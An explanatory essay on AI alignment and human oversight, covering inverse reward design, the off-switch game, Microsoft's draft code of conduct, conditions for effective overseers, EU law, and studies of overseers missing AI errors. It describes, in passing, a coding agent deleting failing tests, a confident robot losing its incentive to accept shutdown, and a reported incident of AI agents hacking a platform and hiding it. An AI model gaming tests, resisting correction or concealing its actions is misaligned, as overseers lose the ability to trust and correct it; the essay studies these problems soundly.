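Engineers have tried to close the gap between instruction and intention by building systems that treat an instruction as a clue. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed one such method in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). A reward function is a formula that awards a machine points for outcomes, and designers write it with particular situations in mind. Under their proposal, the machine does not take the written reward $\tilde{R}$ as its goal. It uses it to infer the reward $R$ that the designer really had in mind:

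$$P(R \mid \tilde{R}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{R} \mid R, \tilde{M})\,P(R)$$

Here $\tilde{M}$ is the environment the designer had in mind. The method assumes that designers write rewards that work well where they test them. The better the behaviour that $\tilde{R}$ produces in $\tilde{M}$ scores under $R$, the more likely a designer who wanted $R$ would be to write $\tilde{R}$.

Suppose a designer develops an office delivery robot in a dry building and writes a reward that counts only distance. Later a pipe bursts in the corridor. The designer may not mind the robot driving through water, or water may ruin it. The reward worked equally well in the dry building either way, so it contains no information about water, and the robot should be as unsure about water as it was at the start. If it plans for the worse possibility, it will go around the water. But if the test building had had puddles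 and the designer had left water out of the reward, the omission would be evidence that water is harmless.

The robot can reason like this only if it can already detect water and treats it as something a designer might care about. Real offices also contain many things that were not in the test building, and a robot cautious enough to avoid all of them will deliver very little coffee.

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a more general setting, now often called an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the robot has to learn this from what she does. Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) gives a small example. A person named Harriet first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $p$ dollars to Harriet, and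 a staple is worth $1-p$ dollars.

If $p$ is 0.52, she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would do best to make two paperclips, which are worth $1.04, while one of each is worth $1. But the robot would take two paperclips as a sign to make 90 more, for a total value of $92 \times 0.52 = \$47.84$. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is $51. So she does better to make one of each, which is worth slightly less in itself but gives the robot more useful information, much as a robot arm can exaggerate a reach to show which bottle it is going for.

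This depends on the robot having a good model of how Harriet behaves. If she makes two paperclips because the staple machine has jammed, the robot will misread her and make 90 more. Gabriel cites work suggesting that it may be impossible to infer what people want from their behaviour without controversial assumptions about how rational they are.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), also by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines whether a robot built this way would let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. Its objective is to benefit her, but it is uncertain how much the action would do so. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game in which the action's value is first drawn at random, and the person sees it but the robot doesn't.

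With invented numbers, suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad:

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone even without a rule about switches.

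Real people make mistakes. If she misjudges good and bad actions alike at a rate $e$, deferring yields

$$0.6 \times (1-e) \times 10 + 0.4 \times e \times (-10) = 6 - 10e$$

Deferring is better than acting only if $e$ is below 40%, which is how often the robot would be wrong if it simply acted. In general, if the action is good with probability $p$, acting yields $10(2p-1)$ and deferring yields $10(p-e)$. Deferring is therefore better when $e < 1-p$, meaning that the person is wrong less often than the robot would be without her.

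| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 |

The main objection to the model, which the table shows, is that the robot's reason to defer shrinks and then disappears as it becomes more confident. This is a problem when its confidence is unjustified, because a robot that is wrongly 99% sure makes the same calculation as one that is rightly 99% sure. People need an off switch mostly for the robot that is wrong. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) similarly shows that a mistake in how designers specify the robot's beliefs about human goals can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Designers could try to guarantee that the robot stays uncertain, but safety would then depend on that guarantee holding.

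A single error rate also doesn't distinguish overseers who are too lax from those who are too strict. Suppose the overseer approves every good action and a share $a$ of the bad ones. Deferring to her yields $6-4a$, which falls to 2 if she approves everything, the same as having no overseer. The robot therefore loses nothing by deferring to her even then, so its willingness to defer is no evidence that she is checking its actions. If she instead stops every bad action and a share $r$ of the good ones, deferring yields $6-6r$, which is less than 2 once $r$ exceeds two thirds. In this model, the robot has a motive to bypass an overseer who is far too strict, but never one who is too lax.

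The game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth to her, and that she can find this out without time or effort. A radiologist deciding whether to accept a flag doesn't know this. Developers also don't build today's language models to maximise one person's benefit while explicitly tracking the model's uncertainty about that benefit. The game describes how a system could have a reason to accept correction, but people have to test how existing systems behave.

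### Asking what someone meant

An agent can learn much more from a person by asking a clarifying question than it can in the off-switch game, where she can only say yes or no. Suppose an office manager tells a software agent to delete the old customer files, and there is a 90% chance that "old" means closed accounts. If a wrong guess would cost $1,000 to repair, guessing has an expected cost of $100, while answering a question takes the manager perhaps a minute, so the agent should ask. It should not ask whether to delete the files in alphabetical order, because the order makes no difference to her, and a person who gets many such questions soon starts clicking "yes" without reading them.

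Several 2025 experiments found that language models were bad at handling incomplete information. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave models the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Average performance was 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces, partly because the models guessed at missing details early and stuck to their guesses. *QuestBench*, by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, gave models problems that each lacked one necessary fact and had them choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only about 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. A model that could solve the complete version of a problem could not always tell what was missing from the incomplete one.

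Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues found in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* that coding agents had trouble distinguishing vague instructions from clear ones, but did considerably better on the vague ones when they got the missing details from a simulated user. Encouragingly, this suggests that much of the difficulty lay in recognising when to ask. Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents guess when they should ask, but they still indicate what a deployer should test for.

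### Microsoft's draft code

A developer can also decide in advance what a system should do when a task conflicts with human control. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models, which requires them to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). They must also stay within the scope that people have authorised, not gain extra access or hide their actions from auditors, and stop working when their authorisation expires. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if it can't complete it without breaking a rule.

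Microsoft's rule is stricter than the off-switch game, in which the robot defers only if it expects the person to judge better than it would. Under Microsoft's rule, the machine must defer even when it expects to judge better, so obedience will sometimes do harm. With the invented numbers, deferring to a person who is wrong half the time yields 1, compared with 2 for acting. The rule is still reasonable, because in the game the machine estimates how reliable the person is, and a machine that needs correcting may well have got that estimate wrong too.

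The code also ranks whose intention counts. Its own rules come first, then the policies of the deployer (whom Microsoft calls the operator), then the user's instructions. Deployers and users can customise a model but can't override the rules on human control or the absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping with weapons of mass destruction. The person affected by a decision has no place in this order. She has to rely on the prohibitions and on a general requirement that models weigh the likelihood and severity of harm, which would do little for the patient who wants to stay until Monday.

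Microsoft is also preparing tests of 15 basic behaviours, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). One checks whether a model that is moving files stops when told to, without reversing the steps it has already completed. The case is well chosen because the person who says "stop" may want the files back where they were, or may want nothing else to move while she looks at the problem. A model that puts them back is guessing which she wants, and is still acting after she told it to stop. However, the examples in the code's appendix are synthetic conversations that Microsoft generated with one of its own models, and good results on conversations would be weak evidence of how an agent with access to real files would behave.

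The code states what Microsoft wants, but Microsoft has not yet trained any model on it and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. In an interview reported in The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, linked the code's urgency to a July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face and sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

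### Cases in which the three properties come apart

Interpretability, predictability and fit with intention are different qualities, though they are easy to confuse because people tend to trust a system that seems to have any of them. A city might use a computer to hold a lottery for school places. Parents can understand why one child got a place and another didn't, and the result fits the council's intention to leave the matter to chance, but nobody can predict it.

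A post office has a machine that reads handwritten postcodes. The clerks don't know how it recognises a badly written 7, but they can read most envelopes themselves. So they know which bin a letter will go to, and it is the bin for the postcode the sender meant.

A programmer asks a software agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. Its log records each step and the reason for it, so she understands what happened, but she neither expected nor intended it. If the agent does the same every time, she will soon be able to predict the deletions and guard against them more easily, but they still won't be what she intended.

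The software agent that opens a payroll file every Monday is predictable and nothing more, since nobody understands the habit and nobody intended it.

The wolf classifier gave the answers its users wanted as long as the photographs had the usual backgrounds, and the users could predict those answers by looking at the animal. Its record of right answers therefore could not show that it was relying on the snow in the background. An explanation revealed this, and made clear that the classifier had been doing a different job from the one its users meant it to do.

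A commander's unlawful attack is the most uncomfortable case because the weapon meets all three criteria. She understands it and can foresee what it will do, and it does what she intends. Its fit with human intention is judged only by her intentions, not by those of the people who needed protection.

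## What effective oversight requires

The commander's weapon did what she meant it to do. To prevent her attack, someone else would have needed the job of watching for unlawful strikes and a way to call them off. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a particular task. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

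### What counts as oversight

The radiologist using the head-scan tool is both operator and overseer, but she is overseeing only when she considers whether its answer is safe to act on, and overrides it if not. People who should be overseeing easily slip back into doing the task themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, then concluded that they could not finish this way. One said that the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

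Oversight also differs from accountability after the fact. An inquiry into who must answer for a missed bleed comes too late to help that patient. It contributes to oversight only if someone uses the findings to change the tool or the way the hospital uses it. A person who sits next to the machine with nothing to watch for or no means of acting isn't overseeing it. Training and good screens are not themselves oversight, though *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report on a 2025 research seminar, calls them necessary for it to work.

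Researchers disagree about which tasks count as oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, exclude monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions, even when the overseer does both. Gaube and colleagues include them. The broader definition seems more useful to a hospital, because the person who compares the number of bleeds the tool missed this month with last month's number may be the only one who can tell that it has got worse.

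### Four conditions for an effective overseer

According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. She can lack any one of these while having the other three.

Causal power means that the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A supervisor who sees a factory robot swing towards a colleague and hits a stop button that no longer works may be alert and well-meaning, but she lacks causal power. An official whose objections the office ignores by default also lacks it. Not every overseer needs a stop button; an admissions officer, for example, may only need to be able to disregard an AI's faulty ranking of applicants and report the fault to the supplier.

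Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Gaube and colleagues describe an AI that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor sound makes the transcripts worse, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager who sees only the score can't tell when this has happened, so she will still turn down good applicants because of poor sound, even if she has full authority to ignore the score and wants to be fair.

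Self-control means that a supervisor can decide on an action and carry it through. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars may have a working override and a clear display, but an ordinary person's mind will wander if nothing happens for hours. Lack of sleep has a similar effect. Self-control doesn't require slow deliberation. Sterz and colleagues say a supervisor has it even when she hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before the robot would hit someone.

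An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could understand it perfectly and still use his override to reject the applicants of colour it ranks highly. Conflicting duties can also undermine oversight. A manager who must both invite the best candidates and correct unfairness in the AI's scores has a motive to overlook unfairness when the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

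Because an overseer needs all four, having plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. As a rough illustration, suppose she has the power to stop 90% of errors, the information to recognise 90%, the attention for 90% and the will to deal with 90%. If these are independent of one another, the share she stops is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

A perfect display would raise this to 73%, but if the override works in only half of the cases, no display can get her above 50%. Sterz and colleagues regard effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough for a given job, which is what a deployer most needs to know.

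### Responsibility plus good intentions

Sterz and colleagues sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". They call a person morally responsible for something if she has causal power over it, knows enough about the situation and has self-control. Adding fitting intentions gives their four conditions for effective oversight, so the equation depends on this account of responsibility.

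This account deals well with overseers who have bad intentions. The racist admissions officer is fully responsible for what he does but useless as a safeguard. The commander's weapon is under meaningful human control by the previous section's definition, but she also fails as an overseer because her intentions don't fit the role.

Negligence is harder to reconcile with the equation. Suppose a radiologist means to do her job properly but never gets round to reading a notice that the latest update misses bleeds in children, and she then misses one. She didn't know about the fault, so by this definition she wasn't responsible for catching the error. Most people would still blame her. They would consider her responsible, well-intentioned and ineffective, a combination the equation rules out. One could reply that she was responsible for reading the notice and is to blame for the missed bleed because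 she didn't read it. This is consistent with the equation, but it uses "responsible" in a narrower sense than most people do. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a legal one.

The equation also describes one person at a time. In a hospital, a technician may know that the tool has started to fail, while only the clinical lead is allowed to switch it off. Neither meets all four conditions, but they can be effective together if the technician tells the lead about the failure. The definition allows several people to be responsible at once, but only if each qualifies individually, so it would need adapting to cover a group like this.

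### Blame without control

The same account of responsibility helps us judge whether it is fair to blame an overseer. Citing Elish's work on the moral crumple zone, Gaube and colleagues warn that responsibility can shift from designers or organisations to individual overseers, who become scapegoats. In terms of the four conditions, a scapegoated overseer lacked power, knowledge or self-control, but others blame her as if she had all three.

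Suppose a clinic has a physician approve 60 AI-written prescriptions an hour. She has the formal authority to reject any of them, but one minute isn't enough to read a patient's record. If a prescription harms someone, the file will show that she signed it but not that a manager set the pace.

Making overseers answer for their decisions can make them more attentive, but it can also discourage them from overriding the system. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has to file a report for every override may let an output through because she can't put her doubts into words. A deployer could reduce this problem by asking her to explain a sample of all her decisions, including those where she accepted the output.

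### Layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, any people who use it and the organisation's rules. The oversight layer contains the task of overseeing, its own people and rules, and often its own software. The same person can have a role in both. Overseers repeatedly monitor the task layer, assess the risks, decide what to do and intervene, then monitor the effect.

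One oversight layer is often not enough. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesigning the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In the example of the AI that scores job interviews, the work divides like this:

| Layer | Overseer | What they monitor | What they can do |
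|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for one applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant herself |
| Systemic | Technician | Changes in scores for different groups over time | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Problems that the other two report | Stop the scoring and propose a remedy |

If the AI scores non-native speakers five points too low on average, the hiring manager is unlikely to notice from individual interviews, but the technician can see it by comparing groups. The technician, however, doesn't know that this morning's applicant was inaudible.

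To help organisations plan oversight, Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other, which suggests that the template prompts useful questions. No one has tested whether overseers catch more errors in organisations that use it.

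The framework also ranks three aims by how demanding they are. Handover means that a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, as when Doctronic passes a request to a doctor. Error detection is harder because the overseer has to find mistakes in outputs that look normal. Synergy also requires the overseer to leave correct outputs alone, and at its best achieves complementarity. If a radiologist corrects 40 of the head-scan tool's 55 errors in 1,000 scans but also overturns 50 correct results, she has detected most of the errors but raised the total to 65.

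### Where interpretability, predictability and fit come in

Interpretability mainly supports epistemic access, since an overseer who understands why the tool flagged a scan may be better able to judge the flag. Verifiability can support it too. If the tool's errors are predictable, she knows where to look and needs less self-control, because she has less to concentrate on. Legible behaviour protects her causal power, because she can see the system's goal while she can still stop it. But none of these properties can create that power, so a clerk who isn't allowed to reverse a loan refusal still can't reverse it when she has a perfect explanation of it.

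Fit with human intention matters in two ways. To recognise a failure, the overseer has to know what the system should achieve and for whom. Her own intentions must also suit her role, which requires more than agreeing with her employer. If the overseer of the discharge tool wants only to free up beds, as the managers do, neither she nor the tool will protect the patient who lives alone.

### Designing the screen and the job

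Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, including exhaustion and time pressure, and link each to the conditions it affects. An overseer who has only a split second to override an output lacks causal power, just as she would if the override button were broken. If she sees a high risk score before she reads a defendant's file, she may notice mainly the facts that support it. Having her form her own view first can counter this, although people tend to dislike systems that make them do so. Software can also select which outputs she reviews, so that she has time to examine them properly. This improves her knowledge of those cases, but she will miss errors in any outputs the software wrongly clears.

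The graders in the study by Faas and colleagues later designed their own screens on paper. Two of the four groups left out buttons for accepting or rejecting each test, to avoid encouraging people to mark everything again. All four found ways to sort or group the answers, such as to bring up special cases. They also wanted to know the AI's strengths and weaknesses. One participant looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the work more than others in the group, who mostly ended up taking points away.

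Faas and colleagues used these workshops and research on job satisfaction to derive 12 considerations for designers, including variety, feedback, contact with other overseers and some freedom over what to check and when. These mostly support self-control and fitting intentions, which designers could easily neglect if they thought only about information and buttons. But making the work more pleasant doesn't always make it more effective. Some participants chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which may not be the ones most likely to contain errors. Some wanted the AI to seem like a colleague, which the researchers warn may increase bias. The study had only 12 participants and did not test whether the new designs helped anyone catch more errors.

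Designers can also change the overseer's job. At the seminar that Langer and colleagues describe, one group considered a remote overseer who responds to alerts from a fleet of self-driving cars instead of watching them continuously. A car alerts her when it meets a critical situation and reports its location, the reason for the alert and her options. The car still makes decisions that can't wait. Responding only to alerts solves the problem of boredom, but she has to understand an unfamiliar situation quickly, perhaps in the middle of another task. She also won't get an alert if the car fails to detect that it is in trouble.

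### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

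The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended, shows no changes to the wording of the main provision. Paragraph 1 requires developers, whom the Act calls providers, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds these measures in or specifies them for the deployer to carry out.

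Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues compared a near-final version with their four conditions:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Conditions it serves |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Epistemic access |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control |
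| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Causal power, self-control |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Causal power, self-control |

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

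The article barely addresses fitting intentions, because the law regulates what people do. Sterz and colleagues expect the Act's large fines to encourage good conduct. But when the threat of a fine falls on a hospital, it does little to motivate a tired radiologist who has already read hundreds of scans.

The law also requires little to support overseers' self-control. Clause (b) requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but someone who knows she tends to trust the machine may keep trusting it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must support their overseers, which could include giving them enough time and rest, but the article sets no limit on caseloads or shifts.

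Even the well-covered conditions have gaps. Clause (c) concerns the system's output, and Sterz and colleagues observe that paragraph 4 never mentions its input. The hiring manager's problem lies in the input, because a score of 40% does not show that the recording was inaudible. Clause (e) assumes that the system can stop in a safe state, but in the air traffic example from Gaube and colleagues, controllers cannot pause an aircraft in flight. Switching off the software that predicts collisions would leave them to work out every path themselves.

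The provider may also lack the knowledge it must pass on. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examine hiring systems that a provider builds on another company's language model. The provider must comply with the Act but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The employer then struggles to oversee the system, however well it trains its staff.

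Article 14 covers only part of what Gaube and colleagues call oversight. It concerns people who can intervene while the system is in use, so it best fits real-time oversight. Article 26 partly covers systemic oversight by requiring deployers to monitor how the system operates and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Neither article specifies what share of errors an overseer should catch, so standards bodies and courts will have to decide what "effectively" means.

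### Decisions made solely by machine

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), addresses whether a person takes part in a decision at all. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right doesn't apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Microsoft's draft code doesn't give the affected person a say like this.

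The European Commission has proposed moving away from this general ban and making automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), which criticises the plan. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a later draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appears to drop the change.

The word "solely" seems to create a loophole, because a company can have an employee sign off on whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual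 decisions.

The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't have the information. The Court of Justice agreed that companies could get round Article 22 this way. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

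The judgment is based on the score's influence on the result rather than the clerk's formal authority, so it comes closest to a test of causal power. It doesn't establish what a clerk would have to know, or how much time she would need, for her involvement to count. As with Doctronic's physicians, a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether she checked.

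## Whether people notice and correct the system's errors

AI systems make mistakes, and rules such as Article 14 assume that people will notice these mistakes and intervene, and that their interventions will improve decisions overall. Lawmakers rarely spell out these assumptions, and any of them can be wrong. An overseer may fail to notice a mistake, notice it and do nothing, or intervene and do more harm than good.

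It is easy to underestimate how much harm she can do, because most of what a good system produces is right. Suppose the system is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, and the overseer corrects a share $c$ of the wrong outputs but also overturns a share $f$ of the right ones. If all mistakes are equally costly, she improves the decisions only if

$$e \times c > (1-e) \times f$$

With a system that is right 90% of the time, an overseer who catches half of the errors does harm on balance if she overturns more than 5.6% of the correct outputs. If the system is right 98% of the time, the limit falls to about 1%. (A hospital might tolerate more than that if the errors she catches are the dangerous ones.)

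### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as the GDPR does; 14 stress that officials keep their discretion; and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Policymakers rarely cite evidence that such oversight works, and Green argues that most of the evidence suggests it doesn't. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were.

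Green also argues that oversight policies themselves cause harm, because they make it easier to adopt a bad system and then blame someone else for its errors. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way in 2016, when it allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of a defendant named Loomis on the grounds that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that if the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

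Green would require an agency to show in a written report, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The evidence would come from experiments, usually with lay people first and then with the officials who will do the job. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the report, and the agency would keep monitoring how officials used the algorithm. Green would let an algorithm decide mostly alone if it has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, but would have people decide without it if it isn't trustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion.

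His claim that people can't oversee algorithms reliably is too sweeping, since his own evidence includes staff who caught many errors. It also covers only people who judge single decisions as they arise, not technicians who compare errors from month to month. But the proposal needs only the weaker claim that oversight often fails and that an agency can't tell without testing whether its own will. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, urge readers to treat any mention of a "human in the loop" with the same suspicion, and to ask what effect the human has and who has measured it.

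### A heart-sound tool that gets worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that tested whether physicians notice when a tool starts to fail. The researchers asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited the advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

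The physicians were right 81.5% of the time on the first ten recordings, so they would have done better to copy the AI, which is right nine times in ten. They must have rejected at least 9.5% of its correct answers to score that low.

As the tool got worse, the physicians did better than it, which means they overrode some of its errors. But they did worse than physicians working without it. On the last ten recordings, where all the advice was wrong, they were right 58.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 reported it.

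Half of the physicians had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise. Schlicker and colleagues expected this group to catch more errors, but it classified 52.1% of the last ten recordings correctly, compared with 64.6% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. Performance changed significantly differently in the two groups over the four sets of recordings (p = 0.037), but a comparison of the last set alone, based on the averages and standard deviations, gives a p-value of about 0.09. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that classifying the recordings first did not help, but weak evidence that it did harm.

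The physicians who classified first identified murmurs about as accurately throughout in their initial answers, but they gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their initial answers fell even though their accuracy held steady, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

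This was less foolish than it sounds. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. With only two possible answers, when she and a 96% accurate AI disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.96}{0.2 \times 0.96 + 0.8 \times 0.04} \approx 0.86$$

Deferring to the AI made sense given what the physicians had been told, but how often they disagreed with it should have made them suspicious. A physician would expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on two recordings in ten. If the AI were always wrong, she would disagree with it on eight. Software could easily count the disagreements, as long as she records her own answer before she sees the AI's. Forming a view first may therefore help the hospital find a fault even if it doesn't help the physician with her current patient.

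Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, and all of them worked from only a recording and a few facts about the patient. Real faults may also be subtler than a fall to zero, or intermittent, and so harder to spot.

### Harsh marks and lenient marks

The physicians could have missed errors because heart sounds are difficult. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which teachers could find the right score by counting correct answers. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student's exercise with a proposed score of 5 out of 10, and was told that the score came from either a colleague or an AI. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair score was 8 and the proposed score was too harsh. The others saw one correct answer,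 so the fair score was 2 and the proposed score was too lenient.

| Proposed score | Said to come from | Average distance of the teacher's mark from the fair mark |
|---|---|---|
| 5 instead of 8 (harsh) | A colleague | 1.38 points |
| | An AI | 1.58 points |
| 5 instead of 2 (lenient) | A colleague | 1.93 points |
| | An AI | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh score less when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. Goulas et al. estimate that the remaining error was 22% larger with the AI label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages differ by 14%. For the lenient score, the label made no significant difference.

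Teachers corrected lenient scores labelled as AI as well as lenient scores labelled as human, but the label matters less than how much error they left under either one. The proposed score was three points off. Although teachers had the answer in front of them, they removed about half of that error when the score was harsh and less than half when it was lenient.

Some of what looks like deference to machines may therefore be a tendency to follow advice from any source. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (2024), Barot, an analyst at the French data protection authority, describes an earlier experiment that supports this. The quality of advice affected physicians' diagnoses whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human, possibly because the physicians had not formed a view before they saw it.

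It isn't clear why teachers deferred more to a harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to perceived ability, suggesting that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, and gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so this explanation is tentative. The effect was clear only among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. A school might well pick such people to oversee an AI grader. The differences between groups are too uncertain to justify choosing someone else, but they are a reason not to assume that teachers who are confident with technology make good overseers.

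The direction of the error matters when checking an overseer's work. An employer who tested the teachers only on lenient scores would have concluded that the AI label had no effect.

### Wrong advice accepted and right advice refused

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these results:

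| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but they still misread most of those mammograms. The exact figures won't apply in a clinic, because a real tool might be wrong more or less often than 12 times in 40, and clinicians may grow wary of a product they have used for months.

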